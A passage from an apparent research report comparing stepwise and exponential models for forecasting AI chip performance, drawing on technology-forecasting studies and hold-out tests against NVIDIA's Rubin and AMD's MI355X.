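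The choice of penalty can decide which model is preferred. If a five-level staircase has half the squared error of the exponential, the fit term of its score is lower by n log 2, where n is the number of data points. The staircase is preferred if this difference exceeds its additional penalty. In the corrected AIC, that penalty is 30, with 24 from the four breakpoints and 6 from the three additional levels.

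| Observations | Gain from the steps | Usual AIC penalty | BIC penalty | Corrected AIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 | 14 | 21.0 | 30 |
| 40 | 27.7 | 14 | 25.8 | 30 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 14 | 32.2 | 30 |

With 20 observations, the exponential scores better than the steps on all three criteria, though only barely on the usual AIC. With 40, the steps score better on the usual AIC and BIC, while the exponential scores better on the corrected AIC. With 100, the steps score better on all three. But the calculation assumes independent observations. A researcher could reach 100 by adding more models trained on the same five chips, and would then choose the steps without having learned anything about a sixth chip.

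Experience with other data suggests that the usual criteria find too many breaks. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) reports that AIC often substantially overestimates the number. BIC does better when errors are independent, but *Estimating breakpoints between climate states in the Cenozoic Era* (2024) notes that it also finds too many when errors are serially correlated. In that study's preferred model of the climate record, BIC gave twelve breaks, while a criterion with a heavier penalty gave six.

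Chip release dates are known, so researchers can fix the breakpoints at those dates before looking at the speeds and avoid the penalty for searching. In the example above, this reduces the additional AIC penalty from 30 to 6. This works for datasheets but is harder for training runs, because old and new chips are used alongside each other for years.

### Bai and Perron's methods

When the dates of the changes are unknown, economists usually rely on methods by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. In *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998), they developed the theory for regressions with several such changes. The method tries every permitted way of dividing the record into periods, fits each period by least squares, and keeps the division with the smallest total squared error.

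Trying every division would be slow, because there are about 3.8 million ways to place four breakpoints among 100 observations. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, avoid most of this work with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. The 100 observations contain only 5,050 possible unbroken periods. The algorithm calculates each period's error once, then finds the combination with the lowest total error.

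The researcher must still decide how many breaks to accept. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a chosen limit. If the test detects a break, the researcher can check whether adding another improves the fit enough, and repeat until it does not. Casini and Perron caution against applying this repeated check mechanically, because it sometimes stops too early.

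For chips, the result depends on what the model assumes between breaks. If it allows only flat periods, even a perfectly smooth exponential will appear to have many breaks, because flat periods can follow a rising line only by jumping. A fairer model includes both possibilities:

log P(t) = c_j + bt

Here the level c_j can change at each breakpoint, while the slope b stays the same. The model reduces to an exponential if the levels are all equal and to a staircase if b is zero. Casini and Perron's framework covers such models, in which only some of the coefficients change. Fitting this model to frequent observations would show how much of the growth happened within generations and how much between them, which data with one point per release could not show.

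The theory behind these tests also assumes long periods between breaks, and strong serial correlation can make them reject the null hypothesis too often. A few dozen training runs on three or four chips are far from meeting those conditions.

### Why a closer fit can give a worse forecast

A staircase model that matches every past step may still forecast badly, because it stays flat after the last one. If performance keeps jumping by a factor of 2.5 every 2.5 years, the staircase forecast is too low by a factor of 6.25 after five years and 39 after ten. An exponential with the right slope and level stays within a factor of 1.58 of actual performance.

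The flat forecast is more accurate over short horizons. From a randomly chosen date, the chance that a new generation arrives within h years is h/T, as long as h is less than T. On the logarithmic scale, the flat forecast's average error is then ah/T, while the exponential line's is a/4. The two are equal when h is T/4, or about seven and a half months for NVIDIA-like chips. Beyond that, the line has the smaller average error, although it fits the past less closely.

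For this reason, Farmer and Lafond test forecasts by hindcasting. They fit the model only to data up to a past date, then compare its forecasts with what happened next. This measures predictive power directly, and additional breakpoints help only if they improve the forecasts.

### Random steps and waits

The flat forecast can be repaired by treating future steps and waits as random. Let X be the log of a step and W the wait before it, and suppose each generation draws a new pair from the same distribution. Log speed after t years is then

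log P(t) = log P(0) + X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where N is the number of generations released by then. Probability theorists call this a renewal-reward process. The Step And Wait model of Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, is a more elaborate version.

Patch, Nazarathy and Taimre (2014), in *A Correction Term for the Covariance of Renewal-Reward Processes with Multivariate Rewards*, set out the long-run behaviour of such processes. The growth rate is the average step divided by the average wait:

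g = E[X]/E[W]

Over long periods, log growth is approximately normal, with mean gt and variance vt, where

v = Var(X − gW)/E[W]

The median forecast is thus an exponential again, but it now comes with a range that widens over time.

NVIDIA's three steps since the V100 multiplied performance by 2.50, 3.17 and 2.28. The waits between deliveries were about 2.9, 2.4 and 2.2 years. The natural logarithms of the steps average 0.963 and the waits average 2.5 years, so g is 0.385, or growth of 47% a year, and v is about 0.019. The median forecast is a 6.9-fold gain over five years, with a 90% range of 4.1 to 11.4.

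That range assumes that g and v are known, but three steps give only poor estimates of them. If L is the length of the past record in years, uncertainty about g raises the forecast variance from vt to v(t + t²/L). Farmer and Lafond derive a formula of the same form for their random walk. With L = 7.5 and an allowance for estimating v from three values, the 90% range for five years becomes 2.2 to 22. This range is rough because the normal approximation is meant for many generations, but it reflects the uncertainty from having only three steps better than the narrow intervals from regressions do.

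The variance also depends on whether longer waits bring larger steps. If every step exactly matches the trend growth over the wait before it, X always equals gW and v is zero. The release-timing model described earlier has this property, because a company that waits longer puts everything it has learned in the meantime into the next chip. A delay then leaves speed below the trend line only until that chip is released.

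If all steps are the same size, by contrast, the lost time is never recovered. *Rejuvenating functional responses with renewal theory* (Billiard, Bansaye and Chazottes, 2017) gives the variance of the number of events in t years as tσ²/E[W]³, where E[W] and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the waits. Multiplying by a² gives the variance of log speed. If each step multiplies speed by 2.5 and the waits average 2.5 years with a standard deviation of six months, one standard deviation is a factor of 1.30 after five years and 1.44 after ten.

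Long forecasts depend heavily on which case describes chips, and the record doesn't settle it. The correlation between NVIDIA's steps and waits is only 0.03, but with three pairs, chance could easily have made it strongly positive or negative. The engineering evidence suggests that chips fall between the two cases. A design delayed by a production fault gains little during the delay, but its successor can still use whatever the foundry and the designers have developed since.

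### Futures that share the same past

Some questions about growth can't be answered from past levels with any test. One is whether the exponential is the early part of an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential and later flattens. Sood and colleagues describe the usual explanation for the flattening, that a technology eventually reaches limits of size or scale, or that firms start investing in alternatives.

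If chip speed followed a logistic curve, a common form of S-curve, with growth starting at 44.3% a year, it would be only 14% below the initial exponential five years before the curve's midpoint. 2.5-fold steps could easily hide that gap. Yearly growth would have slowed to 37%, but counting one step too many or too few in a ten-year record would change the estimated growth rate by more than that slowdown. The curve's ceiling would be just 7.25 times the speed at that point. Over the next ten years, speed would rise 6.25-fold, compared with 39-fold if growth continued at 44.3%.

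One new generation is weak evidence that the growth rate has changed, because the size of the improvement has varied between past generations. NVIDIA's three past improvements give a 95% prediction interval of 1.1-fold to 6.1-fold for the fourth. A 1.5-fold improvement would be well inside that interval, yet repeating it every 2.5 years would cut growth to 18% a year. Casini and Perron note that most tests for a change in trend used in economics exclude dates near either end of the record, which rules out the latest generation, and that tests which include those dates usually perform poorly in small samples.

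The latest wait between generations is also incomplete. NVIDIA's past waits have all lasted more than two years, so for the first two years after a release, the record of chip speeds would be the same whether progress had stopped or was on schedule.

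## Forecasting contests between smooth and stepwise models in other technologies

NVIDIA has released too few generations to show whether smooth or stepwise forecasts work better, but many other technologies have longer records. Researchers have used these records for hold-out tests, which compare a model's forecasts with data left out of the fit. In the main contest between the two kinds of model, stepwise models forecast better over five years, largely because many of the technologies tested barely improved. Studies with longer horizons find that a constant average growth rate forecasts reasonably well if it comes with wide error bands.

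### How the Step And Wait model works

Sood and colleagues designed the Step And Wait (SAW) model to predict how long it will take for the best product based on a technology to improve (the wait) and by how much it will improve (the step). The model draws each step and wait from a gamma distribution, which is flexible and covers only positive values. Each technology has its own typical step and wait, but the model assumes that these typical values come from distributions shared by all technologies. It can therefore use the history of printers or batteries to forecast a technology with a short record.

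The formula for the next step shows how this pooling works. Without any other explanatory factors, it can be rearranged as a weighted average:

expected next step = wJ + (1 − w)J₀

w = Mn/(Mn + a − 1)

Here J is the average of the technology's n past steps, and J₀ is the step the model predicts for a technology with no past steps. M is larger when steps within a technology are more regular, and a is larger when technologies resemble each other more. For example, if M is 2 and a is 5, a technology's own history gets 60% of the weight after three steps and 83% after ten.

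The model estimates the waits between jumps in the same way. Its forecast stays flat for the expected wait, jumps by the expected step, and repeats. The result is a single staircase with no range of possible outcomes, so if it predicts a jump a year too early, the forecast for that year is off by a full step.

SAW can also adjust steps and waits for other factors, such as the year a technology was introduced and the number of technologies competing with it. Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies took larger steps after shorter waits, while those with more competitors took smaller steps after longer waits. The evidence was mixed on whether longer waits bring larger steps. With the other factors held constant, technologies with longer past waits took larger steps, but across the whole sample, technologies with larger average steps tended to have shorter waits (a correlation of −0.32).

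### The five-year test

Sood and colleagues collected 804 technology-years of data from six markets: lighting, desktop memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best commercial product's performance on the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as bytes per square inch for memory. They excluded one technology that had only a single observation, which left 25. They fitted the models to the earlier data and forecast the last five years, 2005 to 2009.

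For each technology, they averaged the absolute error on a logarithmic scale over the five years. The table gives the median of these averages across technologies.

| Model | Shape of forecast | Median error without covariates | Median error with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | Steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | Steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
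| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | Steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | Constant growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Regression on yearly changes | Varying growth | – | 0.55 |

If these errors use natural logarithms, as the study's growth rates do, SAW's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.14 (an error of 0.13) and the exponential's by a factor of 1.35 (an error of 0.30).

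The comparison was fair to the exponential in that Sood and colleagues pooled information across technologies when fitting it, used the same covariates, and started its forecasts from the last known value. Pooling generally reduced its errors compared with fitting each technology separately.

SAW's advantage was less consistent than you would infer from the medians alone. Tobit II also predicts steps, but without covariates it did worse than all three S-curves, so a stepwise shape alone doesn't guarantee a good forecast. On a second measure, percentage error, adding covariates raised SAW's median error from 5% to 7%, the same as the exponential's.

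### Results for individual technologies

SAW had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 10 of the 25 technologies. The contest with the exponential alone was much closer, according to this report's calculations from the published errors. With covariates, SAW was more accurate than the exponential on 13 technologies and less accurate on 12. Its average error was 0.41, against 0.42 for the exponential. SAW did much better at the median, but large errors on some technologies nearly cancelled that advantage in the average.

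AI chips improve quickly, so the fastest technologies in the sample are the most relevant. The next table lists the ten whose fitted growth was at least about 22% a year (0.20 on the logarithmic scale).

| Technology | Fitted growth per year (log scale) | Exponential error | SAW error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless data transfer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fibre optics | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Copper and aluminium cable | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
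| Inkjet printers | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Magnetic storage | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Thermal printers | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Semiconductor memory | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Magneto-optical storage | 0.24 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| Liquid-crystal displays | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Plasma displays | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Each model forecasts better in five of the ten cases. The average error is 0.58 for SAW and 0.61 for the exponential, but without copper and aluminium cable it is 0.64 for SAW and 0.57 for the exponential. These results give little reason to prefer either model for a fast-moving technology.

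SAW can go wrong when progress is fast, as it did for fibre optics. Its estimated average step and wait imply a natural-log growth rate of 1.16 a year, which would more than triple performance annually. The exponential fitted to the same technology gives a rate of 0.44, or 55% growth a year, and its forecast was more accurate.

Semiconductor memory is the technology in the sample most similar to AI chips, and the exponential model forecast it more accurately than SAW did. But the study's memory data start in 2002, so the models had only about three years of data before the test began, and both forecasts were off by more than a factor of two. The result is therefore weak evidence for the exponential model, and it doesn't support SAW.

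### Why slow technologies favour flat forecasts

Many of the technologies did not change in performance during the test. SAW's median error was zero in both 2005 and 2006, so its forecast was exactly right for at least half of them each year. A stepwise forecast is unlikely to be exactly right unless it correctly predicts no change.

The no-change forecast beat every model without covariates except SAW. When a technology improves steadily, this forecast's average error over five years equals three years of growth, so an error of 0.24 corresponds to growth of only about 0.08 a year. NVIDIA's leading chip has improved by about 0.385 a year since the V100. At that rate, a no-change forecast would have an average error of about 1.16, or a factor of 3.2.

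Only fibre optics and wireless had higher fitted growth rates than NVIDIA's chips. The median technology in the study improved by 0.13 a year, or 14%. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reproduces a broader list of 28 technologies with growth rates from 3% to 65% a year, so NVIDIA's rate of roughly 47% is high but not unprecedented.

The five-year horizon is also short. SAW's estimated wait for the median technology is 4.5 years, so the test covers only about 1.1 waits. NVIDIA's waits average 2.5 years, so the equivalent horizon for its chips is about 2.8 years. The study therefore provides little evidence of how a stepwise forecast of AI chips would perform over five or ten years.

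### Replies and later tests

Other researchers do not appear to have repeated the contest. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched two databases for studies that both extrapolated technology trends and tested the forecasts on held-out data. Of the 5,498 articles they started with, 25 met their criteria, and only the original study used SAW.

The blog post *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013) argues that the choice of model makes little difference for magnetic disks. Sood and colleagues estimate that disks improve in steps of 0.35 on the logarithmic scale, with waits of 1.25 years between steps. If the steps were regular, a well-placed exponential would be off by at most a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.58 for the 2.5-fold steps of AI chips.

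According to the post, the choice of measure can also favour a smooth model. Buyers of long-term storage care about cost per byte, and a new disk generation typically starts out more expensive per byte than the previous one, then gets cheaper. In April 2013, the cheapest 4-terabyte drive in one shop cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, compared with 4.3 cents for the cheapest 3-terabyte drive. Capacity jumps when a new disk arrives, but the price of storage falls more gradually. Falling chip prices within a generation would similarly make performance per dollar rise more smoothly than peak speed.

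### Waves in Intel's chip density

Long records from the chip industry also show uneven progress. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) tracks transistors per square millimetre from 1959 to 2013, using the densest chip of each year, first from Fairchild Semiconductor and later from Intel. The number of transistors per chip can rise because transistors shrink or because chips grow, and measuring density separates the two effects.

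They compared three descriptions of the record using a small-sample version of AIC, on which lower scores are better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth with one change of rate | −26 |
| Two S-shaped waves | −40 |
| Six S-shaped waves | −46 |

The exponential's doubling time was 17 months before the change and 33 months after it. Its errors were serially correlated, and it underestimated density in every year after 1999. In the six-wave model, density rises roughly tenfold in about six years, then hardly grows for at least three years. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to inventions such as silicon-gate transistors and deep-ultraviolet lithography.

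The midpoints of these waves are 6 to 11 years apart, so one wave could contain several of NVIDIA's hardware generations. The waves suggest that chip progress can run faster or slower than its average rate for years at a time, in addition to jumping between generations. If regular steps were tenfold, an exponential could be off by at most a factor of 3.2. NVIDIA can offset a pause in density growth with other improvements, as it did with the H100.

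The study is weaker evidence about forecasting than its scores suggest, because Burg and Ausubel did not test the models on later data. The six-wave model has 18 fitted parameters, three for each wave. The algorithm that found the waves looked for fast growth followed by several nearly flat years and favored steady periods, so it may have exaggerated the pauses. Going from two waves to six improves the score by only 6, although the two models differ greatly on when growth paused.

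In their only forecast, which they called speculative, Burg and Ausubel projected that transistor density would level off after one or possibly two more waves. Their last wave levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. The H100 has about 98 million, calculated for this report from its transistor count and area, so density has already risen roughly tenfold above that level. The comparison is rough because TSMC makes the H100 and Intel made the earlier chips.

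A smooth model passed a short test on similar data. Tsai and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Zhang and colleagues fitted an exponential to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the model's prediction intervals. This does not rule out waves, since wide intervals can contain both a wave and a smooth trend.

Smooth and stepwise models are compatible over long periods. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the economics of reading DNA, explains exponential trends such as Moore's law as the sum of many S-curves, each from a different innovation. Although each innovation eventually runs out, overlapping S-curves can keep average growth nearly constant as long as new innovations arrive.

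### Technologies as random walks with drift

Farmer and Lafond tested how quickly forecasts based on average growth become unreliable. They started with cost records for 66 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors and solar panels, and kept the 53 that showed significant improvement. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which yearly shocks accumulate.

For their hindcasts, they estimated the average yearly change from the latest six years of data at each point in a record, then extended the latest cost at that rate for up to 20 years. This gave 6,391 forecasts. If τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, the model predicts that the expected squared error grows in proportion to

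τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the average change. With m = 5, the terms are equal five years ahead. Twenty years ahead, the second term is four-fifths of the total, so a forecaster gains more from a longer record than from better knowledge of next year's shock. In the tests, errors fell as m rose to 16, the largest value reported in the main results.

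Observed errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. However, the simplest version, which assumes each year's shock is independent, predicted squared errors only about half as large as those observed. Farmer and Lafond matched the observed errors by letting shocks carry over, so that an unusually good year is often followed by another. At horizons beyond 11 years, they also found signs that progress was slower than forecast.

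Faster technologies had noisier progress. If g is the average yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of yearly changes was about

K = 0.02 + 0.76g

This line accounts for 87% of the variation in K between technologies. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) likewise lists, as one of the known regularities of technological change, that noise is proportional to the rate of improvement.

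This relationship gives a rough check on forecasts for AI chips. NVIDIA's rate of 0.385 implies a K of about 0.31. With 7.5 years of past data and the carry-over that Farmer and Lafond estimated, the 90% range for the five-year gain runs from no improvement to about 47-fold. The noise appears lower for transistors, which have a K of 0.24 for a yearly improvement of 0.50. Applying that ratio of K to yearly improvement to NVIDIA's chips narrows the range to between 2.2-fold and 21-fold, close to the range of 2.2 to 22 calculated earlier from NVIDIA's three steps.

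These ranges are original calculations that compare different kinds of data. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which, unlike a chip's peak speed, respond to shortages and competition as well as to technology. Their yearly figures are also often averages, which smooth out the changes that individual products bring. The study supports wide error bands around a drift forecast but does not test whether modelling the steps would improve the forecast.

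### Moore's law and Wright's law

An exponential trend predicts progress from the date alone. Researchers in this literature call any constant rate of improvement Moore's law. Wright's law instead links progress to experience, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws by hindcasting on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well. The square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by about 0.025 a year.

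Their forecast for home solar power, based on data up to 2009, shows how large the resulting errors can be. They predicted a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The upper end of the range is twice the central forecast after 11 years and more than five times the central forecast after 21.

A model can fit past data well and still forecast poorly, as the worst-performing law did. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed combining Moore's and Wright's laws so that cost depends on both time and cumulative production. This model's forecasts had large and inconsistent errors, and Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison. Time and cumulative production are closely related, and using both gave the model enough freedom to fit noise in the past data.

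Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production rises by a constant percentage each year, a fixed percentage saving per doubling makes cost fall by a constant percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) tested this explanation on 51 technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even when it was given the true future production figures. Cumulative production is smoother than annual production, so it usually adds little to a forecast based on the date alone.

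Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues' estimates imply that cost fell by about 44% with each doubling of cumulative production. If production of AI chips slowed sharply, Wright's law would predict slower progress per dollar, while Moore's law, which relates cost only to time, would predict the same rate as before. Past data can hardly show which law is right, because they include few long slowdowns in production.

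### Where short and long forecasts differ

The studies support starting most forecasts from the latest observation. Sood and colleagues found that forcing smooth curves through the last known value generally reduced their errors. Farmer and Lafond found that their random walk, which starts from that value, was more accurate than a fitted trend line, especially over short horizons. Nagy and colleagues did not start from the latest value, and their short-term forecasts were less accurate on average.

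Regular steps are an exception. If performance rises in perfectly regular steps, a line with the right slope drawn from the current level on a random date is off by an average of a third of a step on a logarithmic scale, because the level may be about to jump. A line that crosses each jump halfway up is off by an average of a quarter of a step. For 2.5-fold steps, the typical errors are factors of 1.36 and 1.26, respectively. Starting from the latest chip therefore helps only if past departures from the trend tend to persist.

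The studies conflict more on the value of average growth. Of Sood and colleagues' models, the regression on yearly changes is closest to a random walk with drift, but its median error was 0.55, more than twice that of the no-change forecast. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies with significant improvement and followed them for up to 20 years. Including drift adds little to a forecast when the technology may not improve before the forecast ends, but is essential once several improvements are likely.

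Sood and colleagues also conclude that Moore's law doesn't generalise, partly because most of the technologies they studied improved more slowly than its usual rate of doubling every 18 months. That doesn't count against Farmer and Lafond, who estimate a separate rate for each technology, because a technology improving at 5% a year can follow an exponential as closely as one improving at 50%.

The direction of long-term errors also varies. Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Tsai and colleagues, however, describe a 2021 study of six energy technologies in which every method underestimated how fast costs would fall, though forecasts based on past data were still more accurate overall than expert forecasts.

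For AI chips, a stepwise forecast is most useful over the next two or three years, when only one or two generations are likely to arrive and their dates matter. A constant growth rate is more useful over longer periods, because errors in predicted release dates accumulate and the average rate determines most of the total gain. No published contest has compared SAW with a random walk on the same fast-moving technologies over ten years or more, so it is uncertain at what horizon one overtakes the other.

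## Tests against later chips and company roadmaps

NVIDIA's Rubin is the first new hardware generation since the B300, so it can be used to test trends fitted to earlier AI chips. An exponential fitted to NVIDIA's five leading chips from the V100 to the B300 predicts Rubin's 16-bit speed to within about 15%. The same method underestimates its 8-bit speed by a factor of 2.5. NVIDIA's roadmap was more accurate than either forecast, but the plans for Rubin's successor show how quickly a roadmap can become unreliable.

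### Rubin's speed and release date

Rubin, like Blackwell, joins two dies of nearly the maximum printable size in one package. NVIDIA lists Rubin's peak dense speed as 4 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. It also lists 50 PFLOP/s at 4 bits for inference (running a trained model), but that figure includes sparsity.

NVIDIA lists its 72-chip Rubin rack at 288 PFLOP/s for dense 16-bit arithmetic, compared with a dense figure of 180 for the equivalent Blackwell rack. The company listed the Blackwell rack at 360, but that figure includes sparsity, so comparing the two listed figures wrongly makes Rubin look 20% slower.

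NVIDIA announced the finished chip in January 2026. In July, Tom's Hardware predicted in *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* that deliveries would begin in the fall. They did, and in mid-November Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the platform had brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. According to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, NVIDIA vice president Ian Buck said on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, which amounts to at least 72,000 GPUs.

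The calculations below use September 2026 as Rubin's date. A one-month error in either direction would change the 16-bit forecast by only about 3%.

### The 16-bit forecast

The fit uses the release dates and dense 16-bit speeds given earlier for the V100, A100, H100, B200 and B300. The least-squares line has a slope of 0.396 on the logarithmic scale, or growth of 49% a year, and an R² of 0.98. It gives 4.6 PFLOP/s for September 2026, which is 15% above Rubin's actual speed of 4 PFLOP/s. A forecast of no growth beyond the B300's 2.5 PFLOP/s is 38% too low. All the forecasts in this test are original calculations.

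The exponential forecast is more accurate than the flat one here, but the result depends on the date of the comparison. In August 2026, just before Rubin shipped, the flat forecast was exactly right and the exponential was nearly 80% too high.

A prediction interval shows how much confidence five chips can support. It has to cover both the scatter of individual chips around the line and the uncertainty in the line itself. On the logarithmic scale, its half-width is

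t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here n is the number of chips, d is the number of years from their average release date to the forecast date, and S is the sum of the squared differences, in years, between each chip's release date and that average. The typical scatter, s, is 0.222. The square root is 1.31, and t, the multiplier for a 95% interval with three degrees of freedom, is 3.18. The half-width is therefore 0.92, or a factor of 2.5.

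The 95% interval for Rubin runs from about 1.8 to 11.6 PFLOP/s. It includes the B300's 2.5, so data from the five chips could not rule out that Rubin would be no faster than the B300. Even the 90% interval, from 2.3 to 9.1, includes 2.5. The intervals are this wide despite an R² of 0.98 because a close fit to a few generations is weak evidence about the next one.

The forecast for Rubin also depends on which dates we count as releases. If we move the B200 from its announcement in March 2024 to December 2024, the middle of NVIDIA's first quarter of Blackwell sales, the forecast falls to 4.1 PFLOP/s, which is almost exactly right. The interval narrows to 2.4–6.9 PFLOP/s, with its lower end close to the B300's speed. If we instead keep the original dates and also use Rubin's announcement date, January 2026, the line gives 3.5 PFLOP/s, and Rubin is 14% above it.

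The B300 also strongly affects the fitted trend, even though it brought no real gain at 16 bits. A forecaster who fitted only the four chips up to the B200, using the B200's announcement date, would have predicted 5.8 PFLOP/s for September 2026, which is 44% too high.

In the same rack configuration, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits. This is the smallest speedup between NVIDIA's generations since the V100, but it also came after the shortest gap between deliveries, about 1.8 years. Speed grew by about 31% a year over that period, compared with an average of 47% from the V100 to the B200. Including Rubin lowers the long-run average only to 46%, because one slower generation has little weight in a nine-year record.

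### Forecasts in other number formats

A forecaster who had chosen another number format would have reached a different conclusion about the exponential trend. The 8-bit fit uses the H100 at 1.98 PFLOP/s and the B200 and B300 at 4.5 PFLOP/s each. The 4-bit fit uses only two chips, the B200 at 10 PFLOP/s and the B300 at 15 PFLOP/s.

The last row of the table gives each chip's equivalent 16-bit speed. This is calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in each number format by the format's number of bits, then dividing the highest result by 16. Epoch AI also multiplied speed by bits when it measured performance per dollar. All speeds are dense and in PFLOP/s.

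| Measure | Chips fitted | Fitted growth per year | Exponential forecast | Flat forecast | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 | 49% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 3 | 33% | 7.0 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit | 2 | 33% | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Best format, weighted by bits | 5 | 54% | 5.9 | 3.75 | 8.75 |

The exponential forecast is closer than the flat one in every row, though the four rows are measurements of one chip, not separate tests. It is too high at 16 bits and too low on the other three measures. A researcher who picked the format after seeing Rubin could present the exponential as a success or a failure.

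The 8-bit forecast has almost no statistical support. Fitting two numbers to three chips leaves one degree of freedom, which raises the critical t-value for a 95% interval to 12.7. The interval runs from 0.006 to about 7,700 PFLOP/s, too wide to exclude any plausible chip. The 4-bit line is fitted to two chips and passes through both, so there is no scatter to calculate an interval from.

The bit-weighted fit is more informative because it uses five chips and follows whichever number format NVIDIA favours. Its interval is 3.0 to 11.4, which includes both Rubin's actual performance and no improvement at all. Rubin is 1.5 times as fast as the fit predicts, so the new generation's gain was unusually large by this measure, although it was unusually small at 16 bits.

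### How NVIDIA used the additional transistors

Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.62 times as many as Blackwell. Both packages hold two dies of nearly the maximum size, so almost all of the increase must have come from packing transistors more densely. The next table compares this increase with the increase in speed in each format, using rack figures for all three chips. The last two columns are original calculations.

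| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin | Step from B300 | Change in speed per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× | 0.99× |
| 8-bit floating-point | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5× | 2.2× |
| 4-bit floating-point | 10 | 15 | 35 | 2.3× | 1.4× |

Speed at 16 bits rose in line with the number of transistors, while speed at 8 bits rose more than twice as much. NVIDIA's earlier chips generally ran twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but Rubin runs 4.4 times as fast.

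NVIDIA says each tensor core in Rubin does twice as much work per clock cycle as before because it processes longer stretches of the rows and columns it multiplies. Doubling the work at 16 bits would have produced more than a 1.6-fold gain unless the clock speed or the number of tensor cores had fallen, so NVIDIA probably doubled it only for the shorter formats.

This was a design choice that no one could have predicted from past 16-bit speeds. NVIDIA could have used more of the same transistors for 16-bit arithmetic, which would have made the 16-bit forecast too low and the 8-bit forecast more accurate.

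A chipmaker can depart sharply from a trend, as happened with 8-bit integer arithmetic. Rubin performs only 0.25 quadrillion of these operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware, slightly fewer than the B300 and one-eighteenth as many as the B200. Extending the rising trend from the A100 to the B200 would have predicted a further increase.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reports 4-bit performance of 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell, but this fivefold increase is exaggerated because only the Rubin figure includes sparsity. Without sparsity, Rubin's peak is 3.5 times the B200's and 2.3 times the B300's. Sparsity also helps less on Rubin, where it raises the 4-bit peak by 43% instead of doubling it.

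Rubin may still improve on Blackwell by more than its 1.6-fold gain in 16-bit speed. NVIDIA projects that a Rubin system can train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as a Blackwell system would need. That would be a fourfold gain per chip, close to the 3.5-fold gain in dense 4-bit speed. The projection is for a mixture of experts, a favourable kind of model that uses only part of its network for each piece of text.

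### The same test on AMD's chips

AMD's Instinct accelerators also improve in large steps. Their 16-bit speed rose from 380 TFLOP/s in the MI250X to 1,300 in the MI300X. The MI325X, a year later, had more memory but the same computing speed, much like NVIDIA's H200. The next increase in speed came in June 2025 with the MI355X, which reaches about 2,500 TFLOP/s, based on Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison with NVIDIA's best chip.

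The two steps were 3.4-fold after 2.1 years and 1.9-fold after 1.5 years. As with Rubin, the shorter wait brought the smaller step. This matches the release-timing model's prediction, although two steps are too few to establish a rule.

A hold-out test on AMD's chips gives a result similar to the one for Rubin at 16 bits. An exponential through the MI250X and the MI300X rises by about 81% a year and gives about 3,200 TFLOP/s for June 2025, roughly a quarter too high. A forecast of no change, at 1,300 TFLOP/s, is too low by almost half. For both makers, the exponential overestimated the next chip's 16-bit performance, but by much less than a forecast of no change underestimated it.

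The two results are not fully independent. AMD and NVIDIA both use TSMC's processes and the same few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, so a pause at those suppliers would affect both.

### A forecast from physical limits

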